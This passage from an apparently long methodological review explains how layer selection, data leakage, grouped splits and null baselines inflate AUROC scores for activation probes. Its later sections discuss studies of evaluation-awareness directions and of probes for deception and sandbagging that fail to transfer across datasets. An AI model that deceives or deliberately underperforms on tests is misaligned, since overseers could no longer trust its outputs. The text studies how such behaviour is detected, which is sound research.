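A commentary, *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed the inflation mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. When a sample is small, only an unusually large estimate can pass a strict threshold, so most of the published estimates are large partly by chance. The two explanations are compatible, and the table of best scores also shows that selection inflates scores most when there are few cases.

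Choosing a token position is much like choosing a time window in recordings of brain waves, where researchers average the signal over that window. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study whose researchers openly reported choosing their time windows after looking at the difference between conditions. The review adds that researchers often alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that removing outliers or dividing cases into subgroups can also be circular, when the researcher bases the rule on the data and the rule is related to the outcome.

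### Flexibility without a search

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) studied the same concern in psychology by simulating experiments with no real effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, include a covariate and drop an experimental condition. When all four options were available, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave a significant result in about 60% of simulations. Replication Index's critique of the paper, *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), repeats this figure. Each option has a counterpart in the table of decisions. For example, a second outcome measure resembles a second definition of giving in.

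A researcher who computes only one AUROC can still report an inflated score, for a reason Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They use "fishing" to mean running many tests and reporting the best. They think it is more common for a researcher to run one test, but one that would have been replaced by another, equally reasonable test if the data had looked different. They write the result as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, φ is the set of analysis choices and T is the test statistic. Because the choices depend on the data, the usual error rate doesn't apply, even though the researcher never saw a second result.

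Their example is a maths test given to Democrats and Republicans in two versions, one framed around health care and one around the military. The theory is that framing matters. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and after seeing the data, an honest researcher can end up choosing the one that fits.

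In a study of activations, this might happen when a researcher plots the transcripts along a direction and notices several held-firm cases among those that gave in. The researcher reads them, finds that the model avoided the question, decides that they aren't really cases of holding firm, and removes them. The decision is sensible, and the researcher computes only one AUROC. But nobody reread the held-firm cases that scored as predicted, and some of those may be just as evasive. If the plot is a good guide to which version of the analysis will score highest, the single AUROC is inflated almost as much as the best of all the versions would be. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) argues that choices in preparing the data matter as much as choices in analysing it.

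### Circuits and features

Interpretability researchers have begun to measure how much their conclusions depend on such choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names mentioned earlier. He varied seven settings, including the search objective, the way of disabling a component, the measure of success and the random seed, using only options from published implementations. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

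The grid had 15,840 combinations after one search objective failed to run, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. An analyst using defensible settings could have reached either conclusion without learning of the other.

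Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time on the same comparison, so the discovered circuits do contain information. With the measure of success held fixed, the most influential of the seven settings, the original rate was still 59.4%. The results cover one small model and one task, and they don't measure how often a published circuit is wrong.

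Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined how researchers choose the token at which to take a measurement, a choice few notice they are making. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. To test whether a latent matters, researchers remove its contribution at one token and measure how much the model's next-word predictions change. They usually pick the token where the latent is most active, and that token depends on the dictionary. Two dictionaries can therefore lead to measurements at different tokens, even for nominally the same latent.

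Noël trained six autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model. All six started from the same initial weights, so that each latent could be matched across them, and differed in one training choice each. Between any two autoencoders, the selected token was the same for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% for a random choice among the tokens where the latent was active. Agreement was worse with a larger set of texts, because there were more tokens to choose from.

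Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring them at different tokens. When Noël measured each of the six dictionaries at tokens chosen for that dictionary, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects came from latents appearing to matter more in some dictionaries than in others. With all six measured at the same tokens, that share became indistinguishable from zero. On a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared tokens. These figures come from latents that were active at common tokens in all six dictionaries, about half of those tested on the first model and a third on the second.

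Dividing the measured effect by the size of the intervention also reversed one of Noël's results. The rarest latents of a trained dictionary had 0.68 times the raw effect of matched latents from a random dictionary, but 1.69 times the effect after this division, and both differences were statistically significant. An earlier draft of the paper had concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent at all, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after controlling for position.

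### A probe whose layer came from its test set

Feng and colleagues' study also contains a small, clearly documented case of using held-out data to make a choice. Their main experiments concern individual neurons in reasoning models, and the probe is secondary. They wanted to know whether changing certain neurons in QwQ-32B weakened an internal sign of evaluation awareness as well as the model's written remarks about being tested. This required a direction that separates test-like texts from texts typical of ordinary use.

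In one analysis, researchers held out 120 of 400 labelled texts, 60 of each kind, and used the other 280 to fit a difference-in-means direction at each of 63 layers. They scored each direction on the 120 held-out texts and kept the best, which was at layer 63 and had an AUROC of 0.814. They used the same 120 texts to choose the cutoff for classifying a text as test-like, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.767.

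Choosing the best layer can't explain most of the 0.814 AUROC. With 60 cases per group and no signal, the best of 63 independent layers would average about 0.62. Feng and colleagues also scored ten random directions at layer 63, which averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102. That baseline isn't quite fair, because layer 63 was chosen for the fitted direction's high score. If random directions scored about the same at every layer, and the layers were independent, the best of 63 would average about 0.72, still well below 0.814. The standard error of an AUROC this high is about 0.04 with 120 cases, so a new set of texts might give a score a few hundredths lower.

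Choosing the cutoff on the same 120 cases also inflates the accuracy. A direction that is pure noise will then get an average balanced accuracy of about 0.55, before any choice of layer. The researchers appropriately describe their classification as descriptive.

The effect on the study's conclusions is probably small. The researchers froze the directions before they examined the neurons, and they used different texts to measure the effect of changing those neurons. Choosing the layer for its AUROC gave the selected neurons no obvious advantage over the random ones used for comparison. The researchers could also have avoided the problem, with no drawback, by choosing the layer by its AUROC on the 280 training texts and keeping the other 120 for a single final score. This would have worked because they fitted the direction without using the training texts' true labels, attaching both possible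 answers, "testing" and "deployment", to every text.

### Keeping the choice apart from the score

The most direct remedy is to split the cases into a training set for fitting directions, a validation set for choosing among them, and an untouched test set for scoring the chosen direction once. In the example with 60 uninformative layers, the chosen direction would average 0.69 on the validation set and 0.5 on the test set, and only the test score would count as the result. If the researcher dislikes that score, changes the pooling and tries again on the same test set, it becomes a second validation set.

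A three-way split is expensive when there are only 100 transcripts. Nested cross-validation makes better use of them:

1. Divide the cases into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to compare all 720 analyses.
3. Refit the winner on those four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the five AUROCs.

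With five-fold cross-validation in step 2, this takes about 18,000 fits, which is manageable for a difference in means because each fit needs only two averages once the activations are on disk. Everything that depends on the labels has to happen inside the loop. A researcher who picks the layer using all the cases and then cross-validates only the weights repeats the mistake in the brain-imaging demonstration. Kriegeskorte and colleagues insist on a fresh selection for every fold. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average describes how well the search procedure works rather than any one direction.

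Researchers can also choose by a rule that doesn't involve the outcome. In brain imaging, they might select a region by its anatomy. For a language model, they could use the layer from an earlier study or one at a set depth. Maruyama and Pace, who tracked directions for harmful requests through the training of the open model Olmo 3 7B, partly followed such a rule. They chose layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC for general harmfulness in the finished model, then used it for all 39 training checkpoints and all seven categories of harm. The choice could still inflate that AUROC, but using one layer throughout kept them from picking the highest-scoring layer for each checkpoint or category.

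Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that choosing voxels by their total response to two conditions can bias a test of the difference between them if one condition has more data, even though the rule looks neutral. The average for the condition with less data is noisier, so the rule favours voxels where that average happened to be high. Choosing a layer by overall activity could have the same effect when far fewer transcripts show the model giving in than holding firm.

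The remaining option is to report every analysis. A plot of AUROC at all 60 layers lets readers distinguish a broad plateau from a single spike, which is more likely to be luck. Mahale proposes a stricter version for circuits, where the analyst lists the defensible settings in advance and reports what share of them support the claim. For measurements on latents, Noël asks researchers to state which token they used and how many they tried. The best score is still inflated even when every analysis is reported. Full reporting also requires researchers to have kept a record of their analyses, including those they ruled out after a glance at the data and never ran.

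## How should data be held out and chance be measured?

A held-out score is good evidence only if the held-out cases are unrelated to the cases used for fitting and the researcher knows what score chance alone would give. Keeping the cases unrelated is hard because transcripts often share a source. A dataset may contain several replies to one prompt, several prompts built from one template, or several questions about one person.

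### Twenty replies to one prompt

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts that each contain a false claim and samples 20 replies to each. The model agrees with the claim in every reply to ten of the prompts and disagrees in every reply to the other ten. The 400 transcripts cover only 20 different situations. If the researcher records the activation just before the reply, all 20 replies to a prompt share one activation, so the dataset has 20 distinct points. Activations from the end of each reply differ, but those from the same prompt still reflect its topic and wording.

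Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for how much information this costs. If each group has m cases and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, then N cases tell us about as much about an average as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 transcripts are worth about 38.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect of treating recordings from the same participant as independent in studies that use wearable sensors and phones to predict health outcomes. A participant corresponds to a prompt, and each stretch of recording, called a window, corresponds to a reply. Alve simulated 20 to 80 participants with 8 to 30 windows each and no real effect. A test that made this assumption, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, found an effect in 70% to 80% of the simulations, and adding participants did not lower that rate.

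### How a random split leaks the prompt

If a researcher assigns individual replies to training and test sets at random, most prompts end up in both. With ten replies per prompt and a quarter of the replies held out, the chance of this for any one prompt is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all ten replies land in training and that all ten land in the test set.

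In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compared two ways of splitting data for detectors that use activations to tell correct answers from made-up ones. They sampled ten answers per question, then split the data either by answer or by question, which keeps all the answers to a question in the same set. On one set of questions, an existing detector called HARP had an AUROC of 0.81 when they split by answer and 0.68 when they split by question. When answers to the same question appear in both training and test sets, a detector can learn that the model usually gets that question wrong and apply this to the test answers. Splitting by answer raised the score of every detector they tried, with gains ranging from less than one point to more than 13 points out of 100. Both methods produce training and test sets of almost the same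 size, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which one a study used.

A *grouped split* prevents leakage by keeping related cases on the same side of the split, but the researcher has to identify the right groups. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. A small neural-network probe scored 0.90 when questions were split at random, but only 0.73 to 0.77 when all questions about one person were kept together. The score of a second method, called exact perturbation in the study, barely changed (0.917 and 0.908). How much leakage inflates a score therefore depends on the detector as well as the data.

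Duplicate activation vectors can also leak information from the training set into the test set. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes scored close to 1.0 even in a control comparison designed to be uninformative. Averaging activations over short or templated responses had produced some identical vectors, and copies of the same vector landed in both sets. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same set removed the leak. Checking for identical vectors before splitting the data takes only a few lines of code.

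Overlap between training and test data sometimes does no harm. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a dataset in which 68% of the test cases shared a source rule with the training data. The overall AUROC was about 0.96 with or without those cases. In one legal area, removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained there, too few to rule out chance.

Even with a grouped split, where no question appears in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by identifying which questions are hard. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a *within-question AUROC*, which compares correct and incorrect answers only within the same question. For one of the two models tested, HARP had an ordinary AUROC of 0.78 and a within-question AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

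### Leaving one group out

When there are too few prompts for a separate test set, each prompt can take a turn as the test set:

1. Set aside one prompt with all its replies.
2. Use the remaining prompts for everything that learns from the data, including rescaling the coordinates, choosing the layer and fitting the direction with its sign.
3. Score the replies to the prompt that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every prompt.

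Every reply now has a score from a direction fitted without its prompt. Because the scores come from different directions, they may not be comparable enough to pool into one AUROC. Suppose one fit gives a positive case 6 and a negative case 4, while another gives a positive case 3 and a negative case 1. Each fit ranks its own cases perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the positive case at 3 falls below the negative case at 4.

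Pooling can also push scores systematically below chance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, traced this to the balance of labels in the training set. For example, if a probe is trained on 50 positive and 50 negative cases, leaving out one at a time, with a penalty so strong that its weights are practically zero, its output depends only on the share of positives in its training set. That share is 49/99 when a positive case is left out and 50/99 when a negative case is left out. Every positive case therefore scores slightly lower than every negative case, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

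Ordinary probes show a milder version of the problem. When Austin and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. A score below 0.5 in such a test may therefore come from the procedure rather than the activations. The bias lowers the scores of strongly regularised models most, so a researcher who uses pooled leave-one-out scores to choose a penalty will tend to choose one that is too weak.

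Austin and colleagues correct this bias by dropping one random training case with the opposite label to the held-out case each time, which keeps the share of positives constant. The average AUROC on random data then returned to 0.5. On 49 real datasets, the median AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81, so the bias had obscured real signal. With grouped data, a researcher can get a similar effect by holding out sets of prompts that leave every training set with the same mix of outcomes.

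Another solution is to compare only scores from the same fit. One way is to compute an AUROC in each fold, or held-out part, and average them, but the average is noisy when folds are small. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes a method that holds out one positive and one negative case, fits on the rest, and records which of the two scores higher. The AUROC is the fraction of all such pairs in which the positive case scores higher. For related transcripts, the researcher would hold out both prompts with all their replies. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, this method requires 2,500 fits, which takes little compute for a difference in means.

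Even when the procedure is correct, the result depends on how the cases happen to be divided into folds. Alve analysed phone data from 38 students, seven of whom scored above a cutoff for depression. Across six random divisions into folds, the AUROC varied by 0.19. A researcher who reports a single division should choose it before seeing the scores, but the median over many divisions is more informative.

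### How precise is an AUROC?

Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error that needs only the AUROC, A, and the numbers of positive and negative cases, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and Q₂ the chance that one positive case scores above two negative ones. The 95% interval is roughly A ± 1.96 × SE.

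For A = 0.80 and 25 cases per group, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The numerator is 0.16 + 24 × 0.027 + 24 × 0.071 ≈ 2.51. Dividing by 625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.063.

| Cases per group | Standard error at AUROC 0.80 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.76–0.84 |

With 25 cases per group, an AUROC of 0.80 is clearly better than guessing, but the direction could be mediocre or excellent. Comparing two directions takes still more data. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 takes 36 to 142 cases per group, and detecting one of 0.02 takes 909 to 3,709, depending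 on the type of data and the correlation between the two tests' results. In a study with 100 transcripts, a difference of a few hundredths between layers or probe types is therefore usually weak evidence that one is better.

The formula is approximate but works well in practice. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses all the individual scores, on 40 drug discovery datasets. The two methods agreed closely and differed most on datasets with only 8 or 16 positive cases. However, at an AUROC of exactly 1.0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the estimate is still uncertain.

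A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes independent cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions, and several replies to one prompt cause the same problem. In the example with 20 prompts, entering 200 cases per group gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.84, but those cases are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones per group, and entering that number gives 0.66 to 0.94.

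### Bootstrapping over groups

The bootstrap avoids estimating the correlation within groups. The researcher draws 20 prompts at random from the 20 in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the replies to a prompt each time it is drawn. The researcher computes the AUROC on this new dataset and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If all the replies to any given prompt have the same outcome, it helps to draw separately from the prompts with each outcome so that both outcomes appear every time.

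Resampling individual replies treats them as independent, so it doesn't correct for the dependence between them. In Alve's simulations with no real effect, intervals from resampling windows excluded 0.5 about as often as the naive test gave a false positive. Resampling participants reduced the rate to 10–17%, still at least twice the nominal 5%.

Some false positives remained because Alve bootstrapped cross-validated scores. The bootstrap resampled existing scores but didn't refit the classifiers, so it missed the variation that comes from fitting. A bootstrap over prompts is better suited to a direction fixed in advance and scored on an untouched test set. For a cross-validated score, the researcher needs a method that repeats the fitting.

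### Shuffling the labels and rerunning everything

A permutation test builds a dataset in which the labels have no connection to the activations, runs the whole analysis on it and records the score. Repeating this many times gives the *permutation null*, the distribution of scores that the analysis produces by chance. If B shuffles give k scores at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

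The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models learn during pretraining, used 20 shuffles for one set of controls, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 shuffles, the smallest is 0.001.

The shuffle must account for which replies share a prompt. If some replies to a prompt give in and others hold firm, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each prompt, which preserves the fact that some prompts are harder to resist. When all replies to a prompt share one label, shuffling within the prompt changes nothing, so the researcher must shuffle labels between prompts and give all replies to a prompt the same label. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which studied how models represent the bearing of evidence on causal questions, remapped the training labels separately within each scenario.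 When the original analysis had used the data to choose the probe's regularisation, the researchers chose it again in each of 1,000 permutations.

Alve shows why a permutation test should repeat the search for the best pipeline on every shuffled dataset. In simulations with no effect, an analysis picked the best of eight candidate pipelines. The test gave a false positive 24% of the time when it reran only the winning pipeline on each shuffled dataset, and 4% of the time when it repeated the whole search. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the null from 0.667 to 0.719, because each null score was then also the best of eight. These rates come from only 25 to 30 simulations per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

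How data are divided into folds can also depend on the labels, because researchers often balance outcomes across folds. Alve at first kept the original folds while shuffling the labels of a dataset on depression and physical activity, and the null AUROC averaged 0.471. Building new folds for each shuffle raised the average to between 0.49 and 0.50. This is probably the effect Austin and colleagues describe, in which folds balanced for the real labels are unbalanced for the shuffled ones. A null that is too low makes the real score look better than it is. The conclusion still held here, because the real AUROC was 0.928 and none of the 201 shuffles with new folds reached it.

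Ridge regression can be tested against thousands of label shuffles without refitting for each one, because its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen a benchmark during training, computes that matrix once per layer and set of folds, then reuses it for every shuffle. The researchers estimate that 1,000 permutations over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression doesn't have this property, so it must be refitted each time.

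A permutation test can repeat only the steps written into its code. If the researcher changed the definition of "giving in" after looking at an early plot, the shuffled analyses all use the new definition without repeating the decision to change it.

### A null for the best of many layers

When a researcher scans many layers or token positions and reports the best score, the chance baseline should also use the best score from a scan. To build this baseline, called the *max-statistic null*, the researcher reruns the full scan on each shuffled dataset and keeps only the highest AUROC from each scan.

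Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used this method to test a direction for true and false statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The data were 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 200 shuffles, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs, repeated the scan over 29 layers and recorded the best held-out AUROC. These best scores averaged 0.588, and 95% were below 0.664. With the original labels, the best score was 0.938, higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so p = 1/201.

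The null average is lower than the roughly 0.62 that 29 independent layers would give, as we'd expect when neighbouring layers have similar scores. The method accounts for these correlations because it scores every shuffle on the same layers. It also gives a single threshold for the whole curve, 0.664, which the best of the 29 layers exceeds in only 5% of shuffles.

This shuffled-label null measures only how much the choice of layer and sign could inflate the score. It doesn't test for overfitted weights, because Vicidomini's direction is the main axis of the differences within pairs, and swapping the labels in a pair can reverse the axis's sign but cannot rotate it. If the direction were a difference in means, it would change on every shuffle, so the same test would also cover the fitting of the weights.

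A shuffled-label baseline is too easy to beat if it averages over layers instead of taking the maximum. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels to predict whether models answered medical questions correctly. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The real scores of 0.71 to 0.77 are still higher than 0.622, but by a smaller margin.

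Some measures also need a separate null distribution for each layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the null range for its measure of how far representations fuse was much wider at layers with a low effective dimension. By contrast, when a fixed direction is evaluated on a separate test set and no scores are tied, the spread of AUROC under shuffled labels depends only on the group sizes.

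### What random directions can and can't show

Many studies compare a fitted direction with random ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did this in six open-weight models, using a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts to separate 100 prompts in an honesty benchmark from 100 real user conversations. At the best layer, the direction's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. Random directions scored about 0.5 at every layer, which the researchers took as confirmation that the separation was specific to their direction.

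That control can't detect overfitting, because the random directions were not fitted to any data. Their AUROCs would average 0.5 on any dataset, including the 16 pairs used to build the real direction, even if the two groups were completely different. This is because each random direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one has an AUROC of 0.9, the other has an AUROC of 0.1.

Only the spread of the random scores is informative. A wide spread means the groups differ so broadly that many arbitrary directions separate them. In Feng and colleagues' study, the scores of ten random directions had a standard deviation of 0.102, about twice what the group sizes alone would produce. In the evaluation-awareness study, the scores stayed close to 0.5, which suggests that an arbitrary direction would rarely reach 0.7.

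The study's better protection against overfitted weights was taking the 16 pairs from outside the test datasets. However, the researchers still used the test scores to choose the best layer, and the direction's sign was not stable. Several layers scored below chance, especially in the Olmo models. When the researchers averaged over tokens in one Nvidia model, the middle layers scored about 0.3, meaning the direction ranked the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order. A more demanding null test would randomly swap the two labels within each of the 16 pairs (65,536 possible combinations), rebuild the direction at every layer and keep the best score.

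Random directions were a more useful baseline elsewhere in the same study, when the researchers tested whether prompts that scored as more test-like also led the model to write that it was being tested. They took the strongest correlation at any layer, ignoring its sign, so positive and negative values could no longer cancel out. The fitted direction's strongest correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and random directions did better in four of them. Without that baseline, a correlation of 0.1 might have looked like a weak but real link.

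Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, compared three kinds of null direction in a pre-registered study. They measured how far adding a direction changed a model's answers, so their results concern steering and not AUROC. The real direction was the average difference within 128 pairs of activations from Qwen3-14B, and it was meant to make the model less sycophantic. They scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Each null family had 320 directions:

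| Null family | How a direction is made | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that beat the real effect of 4.23 | Spread of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction in activation space | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Main subspace | Random mix of the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Sign-shuffled | Flip random pairs, then average again | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

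Random directions are the weakest baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real direction, and many point where activations hardly vary. Restricting them to the main subspace, where activations vary most, gives a fairer comparison. Sign-shuffling also keeps the original pairs and the fitting method, and removes only the consistent labelling. The real direction met the pre-registered threshold of p < 0.01 against both sets of random directions but not against the sign-shuffled directions, where p was 0.016 after correction for multiple tests.

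The third result is less damaging than it appears, because all four sign-shuffled directions that beat the real one were close copies of it, with cosine similarities above 0.80. Suppose that all the pair differences lay along a single line. Every shuffled average would lie on that line too, and about half would point the right way and match the real effect, however strong it was. Luo and colleagues show that the similarity between shuffled and real directions depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction, and that adding pairs doesn't necessarily reduce it. They recommend reporting these cosines alongside the p-value, which remains valid if the labels within a pair are exchangeable.

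The real direction also failed a second requirement, that it should not do unusually badly on its worst items. It failed against all three families, though the researchers had not established how often a good direction would pass. The full test can be passed, since directions for switching from English to French passed it in two models.

The same overlap can affect a permutation test of AUROC if the researcher shuffles the training labels but scores the new directions against the true test labels. Shuffling the test labels too prevents this, because even an exact copy of the real direction would then score about 0.5.

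The result of a permutation test also depends on whether researchers rebuild the direction after each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studied a direction that orders social roles from individual to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the roles' labels, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction each time. The original direction had been built from the same roles, so keeping it fixed gave the real labels an in-sample advantage over the shuffled ones. With new roles, a fixed direction would be the right choice.

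### How many positive cases are enough?

Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that researchers have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well probes work in this situation. They varied the number of positive examples used to train each probe, while using 1,750 negative examples for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers.

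Using all the negatives instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty across the five best probe types when there were one to ten positives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Extra spam examples written by a language model also helped, by about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

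Extra negatives help because, in the idealised model used earlier for a difference in means, the noise in the direction is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. If the groups start at equal size, adding a very large number of negatives removes nearly half of the noise, and the rest comes from the positives. For groups three standard deviations apart and an effective dimension of 40, the expected held-out AUROC is about 0.90 with five cases of each kind and about 0.94 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. A strong signal in activations with a low effective dimension can therefore produce a good direction from very few examples.

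The warnings about small samples still apply to testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure their probes' performance because they had a larger, balanced test set with plenty of positives, which a company with only five known incidents would lack. Extra negatives can improve the probe's direction, but with so few positives they hardly improve the estimate of how well it works. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on five positives and 25 negatives has a standard error of 0.126. With 1,000 negatives, the standard error is still 0.119, and the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to the maximum of 1.

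A few positives can be enough to rule out chance. If five independent positives all score above 25 negatives on a test fixed in advance, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 142,506. That result would show that the direction separates these groups, but it would give only a rough estimate of how many future incidents the direction would miss.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's tasks were also relatively favourable. They note that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and they took the layer for their main spam probe from earlier work. A researcher with only five incidents of an unfamiliar kind would have to choose a layer without earlier work as a guide, and holding some incidents back to make the choice would leave even fewer for fitting and testing.

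## Why do directions that pass held-out tests fail on other data?

Suppose a researcher has plenty of transcripts, keeps all replies to the same prompt on one side of the split, and chooses the layer in advance. The direction scores 0.94 on held-out transcripts but only 0.62 on a second dataset about the same behaviour. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because a direction that had fitted only chance patterns in the training transcripts would have failed on the held-out ones too.

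A more likely explanation is a *confound*, a property that differs between the two groups along with the behaviour. In the first dataset, the model may have given in mostly to users who wrote long messages, so the direction can score well by tracking message length. A held-out set from the same source has the same pattern, so detecting the confound requires a *transfer test* on data of a different kind.

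### A direction that is partly a confound

We can add a confound to the earlier model of the difference in means. Suppose there are so many cases that chance differences between the averages disappear. The behaviour separates the groups by a standard deviations along one direction, and the confound separates them by c standard deviations along a perpendicular one. The fitted direction combines the two, and its separation on new cases depends on what the confound does there:

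- If the new cases come from the same source, the separation is √(a² + c²).
- If the confound is unrelated to the behaviour, it is a²/√(a² + c²).
- If the confound goes with the opposite behaviour, it is (a² − c²)/√(a² + c²).

With a = 1 and c = 2, the AUROCs are 0.94, 0.62 and 0.17. A direction that followed only the behaviour would score 0.76 in all three cases, so the confound raises the score on the first source and lowers it in the other two cases. More transcripts from the first source wouldn't help, because the confound is a real difference between the groups.

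The scores in the next table are invented, but each pattern supports a different diagnosis.

| In-sample | Held-out | Transfer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Overfitting, though more cases might still reveal a signal |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Some overfitting, plus a signal that both datasets share |
| 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | A shared signal, which could be the behaviour or a confound present in both datasets |
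| 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.55 | A confound specific to the first dataset, a behaviour that the model represents differently in the second, or labels that differ in meaning |
| 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.17 | A property that goes with the behaviour in the first dataset and against it in the second |

Even perfect transfer can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about others. All six transfer scores were 1.000. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A transfer test is informative only if it changes the suspected confound, which here was the template.

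### Deception probes across three datasets

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An independent researcher later used three of their datasets to train and test probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has the model play characters who may lie, another gives it a chance to conceal insider trading, and the third gives it a reason to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. The small models processed responses that the 70B model had written.

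On held-out responses from the same dataset, each model's probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. When the researcher scored every probe on the other two datasets, the 30 AUROCs averaged 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging responses in the wrong order in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

Format may be part of the reason, since the role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging responses even in the 1B model, which suggests that some superficial property reveals the label. The study is also limited because the small models processed text written by another model, so their activations may not reflect any decision to deceive. In addition, the 8B model's role-play probe scored 0.9365 on held-out data, just below the researcher's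 preset minimum of 0.94.

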